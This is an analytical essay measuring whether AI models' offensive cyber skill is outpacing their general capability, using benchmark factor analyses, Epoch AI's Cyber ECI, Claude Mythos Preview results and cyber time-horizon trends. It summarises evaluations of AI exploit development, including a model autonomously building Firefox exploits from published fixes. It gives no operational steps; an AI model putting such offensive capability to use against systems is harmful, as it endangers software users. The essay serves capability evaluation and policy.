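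Sparse data mostly makes correlations erratic. Two unrelated benchmarks that share only five models will still show a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about one time in nine. Missing scores are also not random, because developers and leaderboards choose which models to test on which benchmarks. In *The Price of Intelligence*, the average error in capability estimates halved between models released in 2024 and those released in 2026, because newer models had been tested more. The paper had predicted that saturation would make the estimates least precise for the newest models. However, too few models shared benchmarks to look for common factors in the residuals, an analysis that would matter here.

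Epoch AI's analysis of "Claudiness" filled in missing scores with estimates, a method called imputation. Imputation tends to shrink residuals as well as raise correlations, because each estimate is close to what the model's other scores would predict. If a model had exceptional hacking skill but nobody had tested it for hacking, it would receive an ordinary hacking score. Zhu avoided this problem by using only configurations with complete results, which meant dropping 325 of the 421 that met the study's other criteria.

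Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored in the same way ranked models more similarly, and that the scoring method predicted this similarity better than the skill or behaviour the benchmarks were meant to measure. The effect was strongest when another AI model graded the answers.

### Whether the general factor is only model size

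A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The general factor might measure only model size. Larger models do better on nearly every test, and a researcher who runs a factor analysis without accounting for size could mistake this pattern for a general ability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve predicting each task's score from a model's parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix fell from 11.70 to 9.34, out of a possible 19. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but among models of equal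 size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on the others.

A second analysis led Kearns to a stronger conclusion, that the general factor was an illusion created by model size. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns also fitted a "structured capabilities" model, which lets an AI model's size influence each capability directly and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, because accuracy can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

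In the thesis's own comparisons, the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the result. A version with the curve but no information about size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Zhu misread the fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for size and chose the study's threshold for a meaningful drop on that basis, but later acknowledged the mistake. Including size did improve Kearns's description of the scores on two standard measures that penalise complexity.

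The thesis also directly tests whether old patterns hold for stronger performance. Kearns took one task at a time, fitted the models to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the hidden top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

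The structured model's error varied widely between tasks. It was 0.08 on a task about reading a small table and 5.88 on one that requires several steps of reasoning about time. Three of the 19 tasks produced 60% of the total error, and one of those three was Web of Lies, the task with the weakest relationship to model size. Most skills followed the expected path as models improved, but a few departed far from it, and an average correlation can't be used to predict which ones will.

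### When structure and prediction disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or require many steps with tools. They are GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a command line), and two versions of τ-Bench. Zhu calls them economic benchmarks, and they are closer to general autonomy than anything in Kearns's data. Zhu tested in two ways whether they measure something a general score misses.

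Zhu's structural test found no separate economic factor. The next eigenvalue after the general factor was 0.91, below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. When Zhu adjusted for date and extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them. But that factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the others, which suggests it is more a refinement of the general factor than an independent ability.

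In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either a simple average or three factors. The average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement was small but statistically reliable, and it appeared for most of the non-economic benchmarks too. So the scores contain more than one dimension of useful information, even though the economic benchmarks have no factor of their own.

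These results are compatible because, with 96 configurations, parallel analysis can distinguish a new factor from chance only if the factor is fairly large, whereas even a slight improvement in prediction can show up reliably. The predictive result is tentative because it held for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for two methods based on decision trees. The study also kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so it did not test whether academic scores alone would have been enough.

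The disagreement makes little difference to how far a skill can depart from the correlation. Predictions from the simple average had a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations, almost exactly the residual in the worked example. Predictions from three factors had a typical error of 0.433. At twelve months per standard deviation, those errors are 5.7 and 5.2 months.

Some individual departures were much larger. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times the typical error for that benchmark and equivalent to nearly 14 months. Qwen3.6 27B, also without extended reasoning, did much better than predicted too. Turning off extended reasoning probably hurts a model more on hard science questions than on office work, so changing that one setting could make one skill depart from the rest.

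### Why past correlations cannot rule out a jump

A strong correlation across many models can fail to reveal one whose hacking skill is far above what its general capability predicts. Suppose general capability and hacking skill correlate at 0.90 across 96 models. Adding a model with general capability two standard deviations above average, and hacking skill 2.2 standard deviations above its predicted level, lowers the correlation only to 0.89. Yet that model's hacking skill is about 26 months ahead of the prediction.

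A correlation also doesn't explain why skills have risen together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and skills rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but a developer could easily raise one skill alone only in the contingent one.

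Changes in training already affect skills unequally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that larger models keep an advantage on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro even after post-training, while size limits small models less on other tasks.

The prediction *a* + *bg* for cyber skill is based on models trained in particular ways. If a new method adds an amount *c* to cyber skill and leaves general capability unchanged, the new model's expected residual is *c*, however strong the earlier correlation was. Nobody can estimate *c* from models trained before the method existed.

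## Measuring cyber skill against general capability on one scale

Testers can look for a surplus of cyber skill in a new model by comparing its hacking with its other skills. They need to measure both in the same units, because 73% on a set of hacking challenges and 73% on a science exam may represent very different levels of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and the Cyber ECI places models on that scale using only their cyber results.

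### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

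Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. For a model with a capability score of 150, α(C − D) is 0 and the predicted benchmark score is 50%. For a model at 160, α(C − D) is 1 and the predicted score is 73%. The predicted scores for models at 180 and 190 are 95% and 98%. A ten-point increase in capability therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top.

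Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer estimates them all together. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Even with these gaps, a model that has taken only an easy test can be compared with one that has taken only a hard test through a third model that has taken both.

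The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that developers specialise. Epoch AI warns that a very specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field.

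### How the Cyber ECI works

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for single fields, such as mathematics. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the overall fit but re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in that field alone. If the benchmark in the example were a mathematics test, a result of 73% would point to a mathematics score of 160, however well the model did on anything else.

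Measuring cyber skill takes an extra step because the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks and refits everything together, which gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and slope on the common scale. It then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores.

On the common scale, the predicted cyber score *a* + *bg* equals *g*, the model's general ECI, so the residual is its Cyber ECI minus its general ECI. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 has a residual of 5, meaning it hacks as well as Epoch AI would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160.

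Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test exploit development. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. The model gets a description of each flaw and tries to work up through 16 levels of capability, which include reading memory it should not have access to and end with running arbitrary code. Other benchmarks are capture-the-flag challenges, and one, from Microsoft, tests defence.

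The collection also includes cyber ranges, so a high Cyber ECI can partly reflect autonomy, at least within a computer network.

### Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* used the Cyber ECI to assess Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to Cyber ECI scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April 2026, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

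Both intervals exclude zero, so both models were probably ahead of schedule. But the intervals overlap, and the one for Mythos Preview is ten months wide. Epoch AI calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample from each model's benchmark results, in which some results can appear more than once and others not at all, and re-estimating the model's capability from each sample. Models with few or inconsistent results get wide intervals.

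The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April was much stronger than an early version from partway through development, which scored close to GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that confusion between the two versions partly explained why some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. The 7-month figure is for the April version.

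Saturated benchmarks caused the rest of the confusion. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the ceiling on two widely used tests, Cybench and CyberGym, so its scores on them showed little of its lead over GPT-5.5. The ceiling can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, contains 898 vulnerabilities, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70% of them let an attacker run their own code. Epoch AI therefore counts success on 65% as a perfect score, and reports that any ceiling of 50% or more would give similar results.

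The same effect appeared later with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese developer Z.ai. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But on ExploitBench it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, a gap that CyberGym alone would not have shown.

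Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves had exploited. The gains on ExploitGym and ExploitBench are the clearest evidence of better hacking, because both tests supply the weakness and require the model to turn it into an attack. The gains on the ranges could also come from greater persistence.

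### Exploit development and vulnerability discovery

The Cyber ECI gives little information about vulnerability discovery. The best models had already saturated every benchmark Epoch AI found for detecting flaws in source code, so it instead counted the serious real-world vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported, including companies that were using Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

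This is weaker evidence of a jump in skill than it looks, because spending on the search jumped at the same time. Anthropic offered participating organisations up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had its own programme. More searching finds more flaws even if skill stays the same. If one pass through a program has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, ten independent passes have a 65% chance.

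The companies that used Mythos Preview mostly praised it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but this included work by OpenAI's models. Neither report compares Mythos Preview with an earlier model on the same code and budget, which could show whether the results came from greater skill or more spending.

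There is also evidence that earlier models were good at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found these flaws on their own.

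The best-known counterexample is curl, a program for transferring data. Experts have audited it exceptionally heavily, and its maintainers had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at discovery.

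The curl result is also compatible with a large improvement. If earlier searches had removed nearly all the flaws, even a far better searcher would find very few, just as a far better hacker would score only slightly higher on a saturated benchmark. But the result suggests that Mythos Preview's extra skill made little practical difference on code that other tools had already searched thoroughly.

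Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Its skill at developing exploits helps with both, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Human experts then waste less time checking reports, which could matter a lot even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

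### The cyber trend and the general trend

Epoch AI's figure of 7 months and AISI's finding that Mythos Preview exceeded its cyber trend both compare the model only with earlier cyber results. To find how much of the gain is specific to hacking, we have to subtract any jump in general capability.

Mythos Preview did jump in general capability. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from public and internal benchmarks. On that version, Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored only 1.0 point above the line.

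A lead of seven months in hacking and five months overall leaves a cyber surplus of about two months. The interval on the cyber figure alone is 3 to 13 months, so the surplus is indistinguishable from zero.

However, the five months are measured against Anthropic's own earlier models, while Epoch AI's cyber trend includes other developers. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an analysis in which the writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's public scale. Naam concluded that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead, so Mythos Preview showed one company catching up rather than the whole field speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful.

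The size of the hacking surplus depends on this dispute. Opus 4.6 has a general ECI of 155 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's trend would have added 2.3 points in about two months, and adding the 5.8-point jump would put Mythos Preview at about 163. If Naam is right that Mythos Preview was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models, its general ECI is closer to 158. Its Cyber ECI is 165, so the surplus is somewhere between 2 and 7 points, or two to six months of progress at Anthropic's 13.6 points a year.

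The table shows both indices. The cyber scores come from the 23 October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The general scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from the same issue, which gives no intervals for either index. The general scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with their intervals, come from Epoch AI's data on models released up to May 2026. The general score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the 11 November issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which gives no Cyber ECI for that model.

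| Model | Cyber ECI | General ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 156 (153 to 164) | +1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 158 (155 to 166) | +4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 165 | 158 to 163 (estimated above) | +2 to +7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | 169 | +2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 | 169 | +2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 174 | Unknown |

All the known differences are positive but small. GPT-5.5's Cyber ECI falls within the interval for its general ECI. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some cyber scores rest on only a few tests. If Mythos Preview's hacking did pull ahead of its general capability in April, the gap was no wider in October's leading models, which had caught up with it in general capability as well as hacking.

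Differences of this size are common in other fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its 4-point surplus in mathematics is as large as GPT-5.5's surplus in cyber. Such differences can also persist across generations of a model family. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general scores predict.

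Lee's general score for Astra is three points below the 169 in the October newsletter. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it. A two-point gap between a cyber score and a general score is smaller than that three-point difference.

The intervals in the table probably make the comparisons look more uncertain than they are. GPT-5 has a published interval of 146 to 158, even though its score is 150 by definition. Much of this uncertainty is probably common to all the models, so it would cancel out in a comparison of two of them. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of fitting the general index that allows such comparisons, which Epoch AI adopted in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that, under the new method, Astra has a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude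 Fable 5.1, although the two models' October scores were only three points apart.

A similar probability that a model's cyber skill exceeds its general capability would be very useful, but the Cyber ECI still comes from a separate fit that uses the older method. The new method also has trouble with perfect scores, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. No finite capability gives a predicted score of exactly 100%, so the analyst has to replace a perfect score with a slightly lower one. On the example benchmark, 99% corresponds to a capability of 196 and 99.9% to 219. The choice of replacement matters most for the strongest models, because they are the most likely to get everything right.

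### The argument that cyber skill stayed on trend

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a committee of the US Congress in June 2026 that the latest models were not a sudden jump. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), he argues that their hacking ability followed a long-standing trend that policymakers should have noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI are both members of the Forum.

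Meserole's numerical evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview. Meserole calls that score only slightly above the projection.

The gain from 87% to 93% is larger than it looks because scores follow an S-shaped curve. Going from 60% to 87% requires α(C − D) to increase by 1.5, and going from 87% to 93% requires a further 0.7. At the predicted rate of progress, that last increase corresponds to more than five months of progress. This is a rough estimate from one benchmark near its ceiling, but it is close to the jump in Anthropic's general index. The benchmark measures software engineering, so it provides little evidence about hacking.

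Meserole lists earlier achievements in vulnerability discovery. In 2024, an AI system found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during a US government competition. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used the models of the time to find 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. Different systems found these flaws in different software, so the list can't establish a rate of progress, but it supports Epoch AI's view that AI was already good at discovery before Mythos Preview.

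Meserole gives no trend for exploit development, where Epoch AI found the clearest jump, so the two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Discovery may well have stayed on trend while exploit development moved ahead of it.

### Why the Cyber ECI cannot show a lasting faster trend

Epoch AI warns that its method scales every field to rise at the general pace. This happens because the joint fit sets the slope of each cyber benchmark to suit the models' general progress. A model's Cyber ECI could therefore match its general ECI even if hacking had been improving twice as fast as everything else for years.

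Suppose hacking ability, measured on its own true scale, rises by 20 points for every 10 points of general capability. A cyber benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.05 on that scale. If a newer model raises general capability from 150 to 160, hacking ability rises from 150 to 170, and the benchmark score rises from 50% to 73%. On the general scale, the curve that fits those scores has a slope of 0.1. The newer model therefore gets a Cyber ECI of 160, equal to its general ECI, and the two will also be equal for every later model that follows the same pattern.

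A one-off jump in hacking ability would still raise a model's Cyber ECI above its general ECI. If a model with a general capability of 160 had a true hacking ability of 190 instead of 170, it would score 88%. With a slope of 0.1, that score converts to a Cyber ECI of 170, ten points above its general ECI.

A change of pace partway through is harder to interpret. It would first appear as a run of positive residuals, like those in the table. As Epoch AI added newer models and benchmarks that only those models had taken, each refit could absorb some of the change into the benchmark difficulties and slopes, shrinking the residuals. Small residuals in October 2026 are therefore good evidence against a huge leap in the latest models, but weak evidence that hacking and general capability are improving at the same rate. Comparing the rates requires a unit that doesn't depend on the fit, such as the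 length of task a model can complete (its time horizon).

### How far open-weight models are behind

Another comparison in months is how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. If they trail by more in hacking than in general capability, the leading developers may have an advantage specific to hacking.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two estimates from 2026. In May, open-weight models were an average of four months behind on the general ECI, and in October they were six to seven months behind on the Cyber ECI. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best of them in cyber. Its score of 160 is between those of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April.

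The two estimates are nearly five months apart, so a change in the general lag over the summer could explain some or all of the difference. Evidence from closer dates supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In July, AISI estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

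AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released it in October and published the weights in November, so it was four or five months behind in hacking, depending on which date is used. Its lag in general capability was about three months. The two lags differ by a month or two, but they are based on different tests and different ways of counting.

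A longer lag for open-weight models in hacking does not necessarily mean that closed models have a special advantage there. Epoch AI also found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, a skill in which nobody suspects closed-model developers of specialising. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to popular benchmarks. That would make the general lag look shorter than it is, and newer, less familiar tests, in cyber or any other field, would measure it more accurately.

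A model six or seven months behind the leaders is still capable enough to be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Because a fix reveals where the flaw is, the experiment tested developing exploits rather than finding flaws. The model built working exploits for six versions of the browser without human help, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

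Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber skill grew faster than the company expected, and that scores on exploitation benchmarks were more than double those of GLM-5.2. But Z.ai also reports a 50% improvement on its own coding benchmark, so cyber skill did not improve alone.

### An index with four scores per model

The general ECI combines academic knowledge, puzzles and agentic work in a single score, so subtracting it from the Cyber ECI compares hacking with an average of everything else, not with general autonomy. An August 2026 version of the index, built by researchers outside Epoch AI, gives each model four scores instead of one.

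In this version, each benchmark has a weight for each of the four skills. The method multiplies each of a model's skills by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and applies the same S-shaped curve. It also accounts for the score a model could get by guessing.

Suppose a benchmark weights agentic skill at 0.08 and science at 0.02, and a model at 150 on both would score 50%. A model with 170 for agentic skill and 150 for science should get 83%, while one with those scores reversed should get 60%. An index that scored both models at 160 would predict 73% for each and treat the differences from that prediction as unexplained residuals.

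The four skills that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and the question-answering that older benchmarks test. Agentic capability is the closest to general autonomy. Its defining benchmarks include the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance work, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. The four-score version predicted hidden benchmark scores much better than a single-score version did.

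Separate scores could show whether a model's surplus on hacking tasks comes from cyber skill or from autonomy. If Mythos Preview did unusually well on cyber ranges because it was good at long tasks of every kind, a high agentic score would predict those results, and its cyber residual would shrink. If its agentic score was ordinary, the residual would remain. Because the ECI is a single number, it gives the same residual in both cases.

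The four-score version cannot yet answer that question, because none of the benchmarks that define its axes is a cyber benchmark. It also depends heavily on two assumptions. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, about six per model, and without these assumptions repeated runs gave different sets of skills. The first is that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every skill. The second is that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. For a model with few scores, the second assumption pulls all four skill estimates upwards together, which could hide the kind of uneven progress at issue here.

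The method also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. This may not hold for a long attack, because a model that is excellent at developing exploits still fails if it loses track of the plan. The researchers tried a version in which a model needs every skill at once, but the calculation did not converge.

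## How fast cyber and software time horizons grow

A time horizon measures ability in hours of expert human work, a unit that, unlike the Cyber ECI's, doesn't come from AI results. Time horizons can therefore show whether ability is growing faster in hacking than in programming.

### From human hours to a doubling time

The measure comes from METR, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two.) Where it has no reliable timing,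 it often uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The slope, β, determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

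METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original software tasks. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It should reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends.

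A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

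Analysts estimate the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a new record, then fitting a straight line. If the line rises from one hour to eight in a year, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. Kwa and colleagues found that software horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

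A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, describes how changing Claude Opus 4.6's result on every short task it failed to a success would lower its horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% success at a shorter task length.

### Cyber and software before April 2026

AISI applies the same method to its narrow cyber tasks but mostly reports the 80% horizon. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

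In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

From METR's results over the same period, AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software, also at 80% reliability, compared with 4.7 months for cyber. At those rates, the cyber horizon grows about 5.9-fold in twelve months (2^(12/4.7)) and the software horizon about 7.2-fold (2^(12/4.2)). These estimates therefore show cyber growing no faster than software before Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, and if anything slightly slower.

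The difference between the two rates is too small to mean much. When AISI recalculated the cyber trend leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. That range includes the software figure. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tests the software trend by allowing for errors in the human times, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, compared with a 12% difference between the cyber and software doubling times.

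A few new models can change the comparison much more. AISI earlier estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months, which would mean only 2.8-fold growth in a year. Compared with the same software figure, cyber would have seemed to be falling far behind.

Cyber may have begun to outpace software with Mythos Preview. The model was far above the trend in AISI's cyber series, but adding it to METR's software series shortens the doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. However, METR measured an early version of the model, had no result for GPT-5.5 at the time, and warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

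AISI's measurements are no better at that level. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI gave it a larger budget. A model that never fails on the longest tasks has a long time horizon, but AISI can't estimate its length from these results.

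The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. METR has the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a software horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the software rate.

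### How token budgets change the horizon

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. The cap makes results comparable over time. AISI says that without it, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

The cap affects how fast measured time horizons grow, as well as their level. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on its cyber ranges rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power a model uses during the task, with no plateau observed. Newer models benefit most from larger budgets, so a fixed cap lowers their scores more than it lowers those of older models.

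If the cap reduced a late-2024 model's horizon to 80% of its full value, and that of a model released sixteen months later to 30%, correcting for it would add 1.4 doublings to the 3.4 implied by the measured doubling time of 4.7 months. The corrected doubling time would be 3.3 months. The real effect could be larger or smaller. METR, by contrast, gave models enough computing power on its original tasks for their performance to level off, so the cap may have made cyber horizons appear to grow more slowly than software horizons when they didn't.

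The Decoder's *ai offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes an independent cyber series by Lyptus Research, a group of AI safety researchers. Using 291 tasks, the group found that cyber time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Both rates are slower than METR's software figures for similar periods. But the token budget can change the measured horizon substantially. When the researchers raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent rate.

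The budget was probably not the only cause. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* notes that Lyptus re-ran the tasks the model had failed. This gave unlucky failures a second chance but left lucky successes in place, which would lengthen the horizon even with the old budget. If the model's results vary like GPT-5's, with a third of tasks near the horizon succeeding on some runs and failing on others, a second chance raises the success rate there from 50% to 58%. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon grows from 3.1 hours to about 4.6. The remaining increase, to 10.5 hours, still equals nearly seven months of progress.

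### Why the hours themselves are unreliable

4o4-ai's *import ai 452* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a cyber horizon of 3.2 hours in Lyptus's series, above both of Lyptus's trend lines. Its software horizon was about 12 hours, so the model could apparently handle software tasks nearly four times as long as the hacking tasks it could.

That comparison treats an hour of hacking and an hour of programming as equivalent, which may be wrong because the time assigned to a task depends on who was timed doing it. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, as a new employee would. Lewis points out that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from METR's code. If Lyptus timed quicker experts than METR did, its horizons would be shorter for the same level of ability.

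An earlier study, Peters (2025), *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found that the time horizon doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes on these tasks, while Kwa and colleagues put the software horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

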